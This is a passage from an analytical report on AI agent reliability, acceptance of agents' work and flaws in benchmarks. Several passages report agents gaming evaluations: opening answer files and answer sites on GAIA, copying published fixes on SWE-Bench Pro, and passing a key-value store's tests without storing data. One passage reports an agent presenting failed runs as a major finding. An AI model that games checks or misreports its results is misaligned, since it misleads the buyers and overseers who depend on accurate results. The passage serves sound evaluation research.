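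Rabanser and colleagues ran each model on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 questions test a general assistant and require browsing the web, reading files or running code. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran every task five times and, where possible, set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero.

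Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a given task. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the metric is meant to be separate from capability. If approval was correct, the airline agent that approved the same refund three times out of five has p = 0.6 and scores 0.04, whereas approving it four times out of five would score 0.36.

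With only five runs, this formula overstates the consistency of an inconsistent agent. An agent with an even chance of success on every run should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and its score averages 0.2. A buyer should therefore treat a score of 0.7 as somewhat too high.

An earlier version of the metric had a worse fault in the opposite direction. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public page of results, it overestimated the spread between runs, so a task scored zero unless every run had the same outcome. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded about half the time. Four outside readers independently spotted the mistake. Consistency scores from the preprint are not comparable with those in the final paper.

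Two other kinds of consistency concern how the agent works. One is how similar the mix and order of its actions are from run to run. The other is how similar the runs are in time and cost. An agent that solves a problem for ten cents one day and five dollars the next is hard to budget for, even if it is right both times.

Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The group altered conditions in three ways. They made tools fail at random, with timeouts and server errors. They renamed data fields and changed date formats. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

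The researchers measured predictability by asking the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. They scored these ratings in three ways.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. The researchers group the tasks by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each group, average the gaps weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

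Two imaginary agents show why a buyer should look at discrimination separately. Each handles ten refunds and gets seven right. Agent A reports 70% confidence every time. Agent B reports 90% on the seven it gets right and 60% on the three it gets wrong.

| | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Agent B | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help staff find the three errors, so they must check all ten refunds. Agent B is overconfident about its mistakes, but staff can find them by checking only the three refunds with the lowest confidence. Discrimination is therefore more valuable than calibration to a buyer who wants to reduce the review burden.

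The safety score is calculated by multiplying the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule by the average severity of those breaches, then subtracting the result from 1. Low, medium and high severity have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that breaks rules in 2% of its tasks, with an average severity of 0.25, scores 0.995. GPT-4o reads the record of each run and decides whether a breach occurred, so the score depends on the judgement of a fairly old model.

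### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

Calibration improved most clearly, especially in the Claude models, but all the agents remained overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination improved somewhat on the airline tasks and stagnated or fell on GAIA, so newer models estimate their overall success rate more accurately but are not consistently better at identifying which answers are wrong. Even on the airline tasks, most models' confidence was useless for choosing which results to check, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance. The most accurate of the 15 agents in Princeton's table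 of results, at 80%, has a discrimination score of 0.54.

Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The group suggests that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Safety improved, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

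In the robustness tests, most agents coped well when tools failed or data changed format, but several lost accuracy when the user phrased the request differently. This may be partly because the tool failures were mild. The researchers disrupted 20% of calls, but under their published procedure about nine in ten disrupted calls recover within three retries, which leaves about 2% of all calls with a lasting failure. High scores on the tool-failure test are therefore weak evidence that an agent would cope with a real outage.

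There are also reasons to be careful with the group's headline finding. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, so a third of the score had little room to rise. The Brier score depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.83 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.35 if it is right 20% of the time, even though its self-knowledge is the same. Across the 15 agents, accuracy runs from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, but the scales differ so much that comparing their slopes proves little. The separate results for consistency and discrimination are more convincing than the combined score.

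Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and they used one harness for each, so another harness could produce a different profile. They also set the temperature to zero, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The ThinkingBox researchers ran most of their models at a temperature of 1, which is one reason not to compare the two sets of consistency figures directly.

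The group also audited its GAIA harness and found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, could tell from folder names which benchmark they were taking, and in many cases went straight to a website that hosts the answers. The group fixed all three problems in the final version. An agent that copies the correct answer succeeds every time, so leaks like these can inflate consistency as well as accuracy.

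### Would a more capable agent simply be reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues give two reasons to measure reliability separately from capability, despite the first section's objection that a perfectly capable agent would make this unnecessary. They expect agents to stay far from perfect on the tests that matter, because researchers write harder benchmarks as capabilities grow. They add that two agents with equal accuracy can still differ in how consistently they fail on the same tasks.

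ThinkingBox supports the second, stronger part of this reply. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same outcome in all 20 runs on 29% of the tasks. Its successor, Astra, did so on 75%, though its average success rate was slightly lower (58.3%, compared with 61.9% for Sol). Consistency therefore rose sharply without a rise in capability, as this benchmark measures it. The result is also a reason to doubt that consistency has stopped improving. The Princeton sample ends in May 2026 and includes neither Astra nor Claude Opus 5, the two most consistent strong models on ThinkingBox. One benchmark cannot settle the matter, but "reliability lags" describes the models of early 2026 better than those of the autumn.

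The first part of the reply is less persuasive for a buyer. Researchers can always find harder problems, but a shop's refunds do not get harder each year, and an agent may one day handle them almost perfectly. The shop would then have little use for twelve metrics. It would still need to confirm that the agent was that reliable, which takes more testing than most people expect.

### How many clean runs are enough?

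If an agent fails a share p of its tasks, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with n successes in a row is the p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 100 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

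| Success rate to demonstrate | Runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 |

The last two rows are the ends of the range the Princeton group suggested for high-stakes, unattended work. A single failure makes the test longer, so that showing 99.9% reliability takes about 4,700 runs.

A good agent can also fail a test that is too short. If the shop needs a 98% success rate and requires 149 refunds in a row without an error, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 22% chance of passing. A longer test that allows a few failures would be better.

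A few runs of a task support only weak conclusions about an agent's reliability on it. Five clean runs, as in the Princeton protocol, are compatible with a failure rate of 45%, and 20 clean runs with one of 14%. GPT-5.4 may therefore still fail some of the 128 tasks that it passed in all 20 runs. The results can't be pooled as 2,560 clean runs either, because the tasks were selected for having no failures. A task with a true success rate of 95% has a 36% chance of passing all 20 runs and getting onto the list. Testing the list requires running those tasks again and counting only the new results.

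The 3/n rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Repeated runs of the same tasks are not independent, since 20 attempts at one insurance claim reveal little about the next claim. Li and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's average at 62.2% to 68.5%, about three points either way. If its 10,140 runs had been independent, the margin would have been less than one point. They provide about as much information about new tasks as 900 independent runs would. A vendor that reports "3,000 runs" should also give the number of different tasks.

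In such a test, writing thousands of different tasks with a known correct result costs more than running the model. Li and colleagues estimate from September 2026 list prices that the full set of runs cost about $870 for GPT-5.4 and about $3,200 for Claude Opus 5. At those rates, 3,000 runs would cost around $260 and $950 respectively, excluding the simulated customer and the grader. ThinkingBox has 507 tasks, and its makers inspected each one by hand.

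A shop can gather the same evidence from live work by having staff check a random sample of real refunds. The advantage is that these are exactly the requests the agent must handle. At 30 checks a day, 3,000 would take 100 days. If the vendor replaces the model during that time, the earlier results apply to an agent the shop no longer uses, and the count has to start again.

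## How far does accepted work fall short of headline scores?

Software can check a refund by comparing the record it leaves with the right answer. Much of the other work people give agents has no single right answer. It succeeds if the person who needs it would use it, whether that is the maintainer of a program, a client who ordered an animation or the editor of a research report. When researchers have asked such people to judge agents' work, the judges have accepted much less of it than automated scores would suggest. In the most direct comparison, coding agents passed the tests on about 58% of problems, but maintainers would have accepted their work on only about 33%, even after the researchers adjusted for how strict the maintainers were.

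### Code changes that pass the tests

That comparison uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source programs. The agent writes a code change to fix each problem, and the grader runs tests on the changed code.

For a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 of these changes. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They decided whether they would merge each change (add it to the project) or ask for more work. The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

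Maintainers do not always agree with each other, or with their own past decisions. To allow for this, the researchers mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers, who did not know the source of any change, accepted only 68% of these. The researchers therefore divided the agents' acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted acceptance = agents' acceptance rate ÷ 0.68

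If maintainers accept an agent's work on 34% of problems, its adjusted acceptance rate is 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests. The study reports the gap between test scores and acceptance rates with and without the adjustment, and the averages in the other columns can be calculated from those two gaps.

| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge | Gap |
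|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | about 58% | about 23% | 34.9 points |
| After adjustment | about 58% | about 33% | 24.2 points |

The adjustment is reasonable, since it would be unfair to count the maintainers' inconsistency against the agents. But it rests on only 47 human changes, so the true human acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and the gap from about 16 to 29 points. The study's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. Its evidence that a gap exists is therefore much stronger than its estimate of the gap's size.

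The gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so it is hard to tell whether the variation comes from the projects or the reviewers.

To check whether maintainers were rejecting good work over small details, the researchers counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. About 85% of the human changes met that lower standard, but the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores. The tests also excluded little good work. In a small check of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, maintainers would have merged a change for only one of them.

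The review was lenient in one respect, because the maintainers overlooked missing tests, although they would normally require tests. But each agent had only one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human developer would usually get comments and revise. The researchers therefore do not conclude that these models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and they expect better instructions to fix many of the problems.

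The study used one harness, and the problems were small. The human solutions in the sample changed about 17 lines on average. The newest model it tested dates from September 2025, so subtracting 24 points from a current model's score would not give a buyer a reliable forecast.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including 3D design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

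In one project, a client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with the emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, and realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. Claude Fable 5 did this much better than earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude, and a client would not have accepted the ring as finished work.

When the index was released in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. On 240 projects, those rates amount to 15, 20 and 38 successes. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is too small to rank them with confidence, but Fable 5's lead is probably not due to chance.

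Part of the rise since October came from better harnesses. For the July results, agents had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The organisers also set a budget of $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models, because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text. If every project had used its full budget, each success would have cost about $950 with Fable 5, $800 with GPT-5.5 and $600 with Opus 4.8. Actual spending was lower, since most projects finished under the limit, but it doesn't include the time a client would spend finding the 38 good projects among the 240.

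The organisers also built an AI judge to test whether it could replace the human evaluators. It opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. They adjusted its strictness until it matched the human evaluators on four earlier agents, whose combined automation rate was 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
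| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Here too, an automated score was higher than human acceptance of the same work, by 10 to 12 points. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it is useful for comparing them. A careless judge who looked only at the picture in one of GPT-5.5's projects would have passed it. The client had asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a rough, untextured shape.

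An automation rate of 100% would be an unfair target, because a second freelancer would not always match the first. The maintainers' study made a similar adjustment for human performance, but the index does not. The index may also be too easy in one respect. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed it and two similar benchmarks and concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could do a whole job. The current figure is probably higher than 15.8%, because Anthropic has released two successors to Fable 5 since July.

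### Work inside a research organisation

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested agents on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received roughly the information a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

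In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch scored the results against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

The rubric items that an agent fails to meet can be the important ones. In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, and it set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about what the models could do. A report with that error might satisfy most of a rubric and still mislead its readers.

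Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

The "no task" result is less final than it sounds, for two reasons. First, two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch would expect of a contractor, and many businesses hire contractors. Second, the test is skewed towards tasks that agents fail, because Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

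The test is also small and reflects one organisation's idea of good work. But Epoch needs this work done and knows how it would use the result, so its verdicts are closer to a real buyer's decision than most benchmark scores are.

### Tests that cover many industries

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created Agents' Last Exam to test agents on professional tasks from more than 50 industries. In July 2026, The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported that popular models had scored below 25%. Two months later, OpenAI listed Astra's score as 59.3%.

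Astra is a much stronger model than those available in the summer, but that may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI ran its own test and published the best result from any effort setting, and Astra's results on the ARC puzzle games showed how much a harness can add to a score. Separating these effects would require testing old and new models under the same conditions.

GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, gives a different ranking from Epoch's. SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialist companies to write its 206 tasks, which cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx but was well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Despite its first place, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes Astra as bad at software engineering.

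The designers of these tests disagree about which work to include. Kan and colleagues criticise Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their place in the economy as a whole. They expect the most expensive models to be worth their price in only some fields, so they test only those and leave out others, such as government and real estate. This is sensible for comparing expensive models, but it doesn't help an estate agent. The best test for a buyer is the one whose tasks most resemble the buyer's own.

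### OpenAI's report on its own agents

Some of the most encouraging figures come from OpenAI, reporting on its own agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Success depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce new models, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

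Agents could finish nearly half of OpenAI's research tasks and none of Epoch's, partly because the tasks were chosen differently. OpenAI counted only tasks that its researchers had decided to give to an agent, and people tend to hand over work that they expect to go well. Epoch chose its tasks to represent its work. Completing a task is also a looser standard than matching everything an employer expects of its staff. OpenAI's researchers also have unusual resources. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the highest spending at $23,000 a day.

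This selection also makes the trend harder to interpret. The rise from 23% to 46% may understate the agents' progress, because researchers may give them harder work as they improve. It may also overstate progress if researchers have learned which tasks to keep for themselves. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing progress, but a vendor that wanted only to impress would probably not report that its agents fail more than half the time.

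### Why the results have no useful average

| Task | Judge | Model | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes for three open-source projects | Four maintainers | Five models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | March 2026 | About 33% accepted after adjustment, against 58% that passed the tests |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | Human evaluators | Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% at least as good as the freelancer's work |
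| Epoch's own work | Epoch, by rubric | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 65% of the rubric, no task acceptable as submitted |
| Epoch's own work | Epoch, by rubric | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 82% of the rubric, no task at staff level |
| Agents' Last Exam | The benchmark's grader | Popular models | July 2026 | Below 25% |
| Agents' Last Exam | The benchmark's grader, in OpenAI's test | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 59.3% |
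| Research tasks of two to four hours | OpenAI's estimate | OpenAI's internal agents | October 2026 | 46% completed without help |

The percentages in the last column measure different things. The Remote Labor Index counts whole projects, Epoch's rubric gives credit for parts of a task, and the maintainers' figure is relative to how often the same people accept human work. An agent that met 82% of the requirements on every task would score 82% by a rubric, but 0% by a count of acceptable tasks if acceptance requires meeting them all. The average, 41%, would be neither the share of requirements met nor the share of tasks a buyer could accept.

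The tasks are also hard to put on one scale of difficulty. Researchers often use the time a person would need, assuming that longer tasks are harder for agents. This works fairly well for coding, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on its freelance projects did not fall as the projects took people longer. Current models can finish some work in minutes that takes a person hours, such as digital art, but still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. OpenAI's 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks therefore does not predict the result on a three-hour animation.

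Even on the same tasks, the estimate of what an agent can do depends on whether tests or maintainers are used to judge its work. In the maintainers' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on problems that would take a person about 50 minutes, but an even chance of satisfying the maintainers only on problems that would take about 8 minutes.

The maintainers' study, the trial of the AI judge and Epoch's rubric measure a gap, because each compares two verdicts on the same work. Agents' Last Exam and OpenAI's report each give a single success rate, so they don't measure one. The difference between either rate and another benchmark's headline score would reflect different tasks as well as different judging.

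### The size of the gap and the speed of improvement

The gap between headline scores and acceptance can grow even as agents produce more acceptable work. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 40% of problems one year and 60% the next, while maintainers accept its work on 20% and then 30%. Both rates have risen by half, but the gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 30.

Acceptance rates are rising quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year, and OpenAI's completion rate doubled in seven months, though better harnesses and a changing choice of tasks explain some of this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that public models are quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

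There is much less evidence about whether the gap is closing. In the maintainers' study, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, which would mean a widening gap, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. Among only the models that led the field at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend in either direction. The AI judge for freelance projects agreed with people on the older models and was much too generous to the newer ones, but its makers had tuned it to agree on the older ones.

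Large multiples can also make progress look more useful to a buyer than it is, because someone still has to find the remaining failures and redo the work. Successes on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold, but failures fell only from 97.5 to about 84 in every 100 projects. At OpenAI, completed tasks doubled, and unfinished ones fell from 77 to 54 in every 100.

The shortfall could change faster than the current figures suggest. If a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently with the same probability, its chance of meeting all ten is that probability raised to the tenth power.

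| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% |

Under these assumptions, raising the quality of the parts from 65% to 82% would still leave most tasks unacceptable, while raising it from 82% to 95% would more than quadruple the number of tasks a buyer could use as delivered. Real requirements are not independent, and the last few may be much harder to meet than the rest. Hong and colleagues noticed that agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. If an agent always fails the same essential requirement, improving everything else will not make any task acceptable.

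## Why do benchmark scores mispredict performance in use?

A benchmark score predicts how well an agent will do at work only if the tasks are sound, the agent hasn't seen the answers, the harness resembles the buyer's, and the grader checks what the buyer needs. Popular benchmarks have failed on all of these points. Some faults raise scores and others lower them, so a buyer can't correct a headline score by subtracting a fixed number of points.

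### Broken tasks

SWE-Bench Pro is a coding benchmark whose 731 public tasks come from the history of real software projects. Like SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in the maintainers' study, it grades the agent's code with tests the agent cannot see. The top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken.

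An automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced software engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same 286 and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the true share may be higher.

An overly strict test lowers the score by rejecting code that does what the task asks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from that benchmark to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python programs. The tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but the name wasn't in the task description, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. Incomplete and misleading descriptions have the same effect. In another task, the description covered one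 fault in a mathematical function while the tests covered three. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a SWE-Bench Pro task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test required two.

Weak tests raise the score because they pass incomplete work. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks by one programmer with help from Claude, found that weak tests were the most common fault. One task required letting users register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied an email address, so an agent could pass without making the new kind of registration work. OpenAI's engineers named weak tests as the main problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The two audits may differ because OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't help much in finding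 tests that are too easy to pass.

The balance between tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak matters as much as the number of faulty tests. Suppose an agent would do 60 of 100 jobs properly, but 30 of the 100 tasks in its benchmark are broken. If 20 have tests so strict that nothing passes and 10 have tests so weak that everything passes, the agent's expected score is 52. If 10 are too strict and 20 are too weak, its expected score is 62.

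Strict tests distort scores more as agents improve. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass those tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Near that limit, many of the remaining failures are due to faulty tasks rather than agent errors.

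Some evidence suggests that strict tests did less damage than this. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the study at the start of the last section, maintainers saw a small sample of code that had failed the tests and would have rejected nearly all of it.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It has since withdrawn that recommendation and has not named another replacement.

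### Wrong answers in customer service

Customer-service benchmarks have similar faults. *SABER* (2025) led the Princeton group to discard 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The audit found errors including contradictory booking policies and answer keys with the wrong passenger details. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy, and some tasks were impossible because they referred to past dates.

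Nearly all of these errors lower scores. On Princeton's results pages, the highest accuracy is 58.8% on *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which has 50 tasks, and 83.1% on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of them. The discarded tasks may also have been harder, so the errors may not explain the whole difference. Rabanser and colleagues found that the errors also made agents look overconfident, because an agent that did a task correctly and reported high confidence could still be marked wrong.

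A defensible answer key can still be unfair if the policy allows more than one answer. In τ²-bench, the airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers upgrade their cabin, and the policy doesn't say whether a passenger may upgrade and then change the flight. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found that ambiguities of this kind affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Without those tasks, GPT-5's success rate rises from 60.0% to 64.5%, while two weaker models gain less than one point each, so the benchmark had understated GPT-5's lead.

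A later version, τ³-bench, corrected the tasks one by one, and two of the corrected tasks have opposite answers to the upgrade question. An agent at a real airline with this policy would likewise have no consistent rule to follow until someone clarified the text.

Other benchmarks contain plainer mistakes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that correctly told a traveller the remaining flights cost $708. The agent failed because the answer key required $1,628, which included flights the traveller had asked to cancel. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an update to a benchmark of office work, corrects ten email tasks in which any agent that copied the message faithfully had failed, because the prompt and the answer key represented line breaks differently. In computer security, *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) found inconsistencies in 338 of 1,507 tasks (22.4%).

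### Contamination

An agent can also pass a test because it has seen the answer. The answer may be in the model's training data, or the agent may find it during the test. This is called contamination, and it raises scores.

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public software projects, and many developers train their models on the same projects. OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task, varying its approach over up to 15 turns. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both a task's description and its fix from the task's ID alone. Because GPT-5 could see the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much.

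Memorized answers are especially useful on broken tasks. One task's tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework used in the task, had added such a setting around version 4.1. By OpenAI's count, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's auditors had judged almost impossible.

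These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their headline scores. A model that can recite a fix when prompted might have solved the task without it.

OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorised answers in SWE-Bench Pro, but agents could often look the answers up. Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark. According to Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026), 63% of the model's successes came from finding the existing fix on the web or in the project's saved history. When Cursor deleted the history and cut off internet access, the score fell by 14 points. It would have fallen much further if the model had needed all the fixes it found, so Opus 4.8 could evidently solve many of these problems without copying.

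*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the same leak in another set of 300 coding tasks. For languages other than Python, the test environment still contained later versions of each project, including the fix. When the researchers removed these versions and retested eight models, none scored higher than before. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2, so the leak had affected comparisons between models as well as their scores.

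A harness can leak answers too. In December 2025, Princeton removed all of one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's built-in examples included tasks from the test.

Leaks like these can change which product looks best. Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes. The Decoder reports that after a different test replaced it, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which scored 73. OpenAI therefore had something to gain from discrediting SWE-Bench Pro, although the independent audit of 100 tasks had found serious faults months earlier.

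A score that depends on copying known fixes is a poor guide to how well an agent will repair a company's private software, because no fix for that software will have been published. When a published fix does exist, a programmer should normally use it, so copying is not bad practice in itself.

### The harness

Zheng and colleagues also measured how much a score can depend on the software around the model. They ran GLM 5.1 on 350 coding tasks in a harness called OpenClaw, with two versions of the adapter, the code that connects the harness to the benchmark. The model solved 19.3% of the tasks with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one.

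With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text file in which details such as line numbers must be exactly right. The grader could not apply 69.1% of these patches, so it never tested the code they contained. With the full adapter, the model edited the program's files directly and other software produced the patch. Fewer than 1.5% of those patches failed to apply. Of the patches that applied, about 62% solved the task with the minimal adapter and 72% with the full one. Most of the 52-point difference therefore came from formatting rather than code quality.

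A buyer would quickly notice a harness that failed this badly. Differences between working harnesses are smaller but still large enough to matter. Zheng and colleagues tested seven harnesses with three models, using the same tasks, instructions and time limit, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.2 points |
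| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 62.8% | 24.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 81.7% | 10.2 points |

The Hermes Agent harness came first with every model, and GenericAgent came last. More expensive harnesses were not always better. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Hermes Agent solved 81.7% of the tasks for $36, while ZeroClaw solved 76.1% for $99.

The harness can raise or lower a score. A vendor's figure may be too high for a buyer who will use a different harness, as with Astra's results on the ARC puzzle games. Independent tests may underestimate how well a model will perform for a buyer who uses the developer's own harness. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes tests that run every model in the same plain harness, with a command line and no special tools.

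### Passing the test without doing the job

An agent can pass every test and still deliver something useless. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose job was to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one on request.

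Two separate mistakes allowed this. The first, which Krentsel and colleagues call a requirement gap, was that the written requirements did not include the rule that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. The rule seemed too obvious to write down, and the researchers admit they hadn't thought of it. The second, which they call a model gap, was that the test conditions were unrealistic, because real users can store any value they like. "Model" here means a model of the working environment rather than an AI model.

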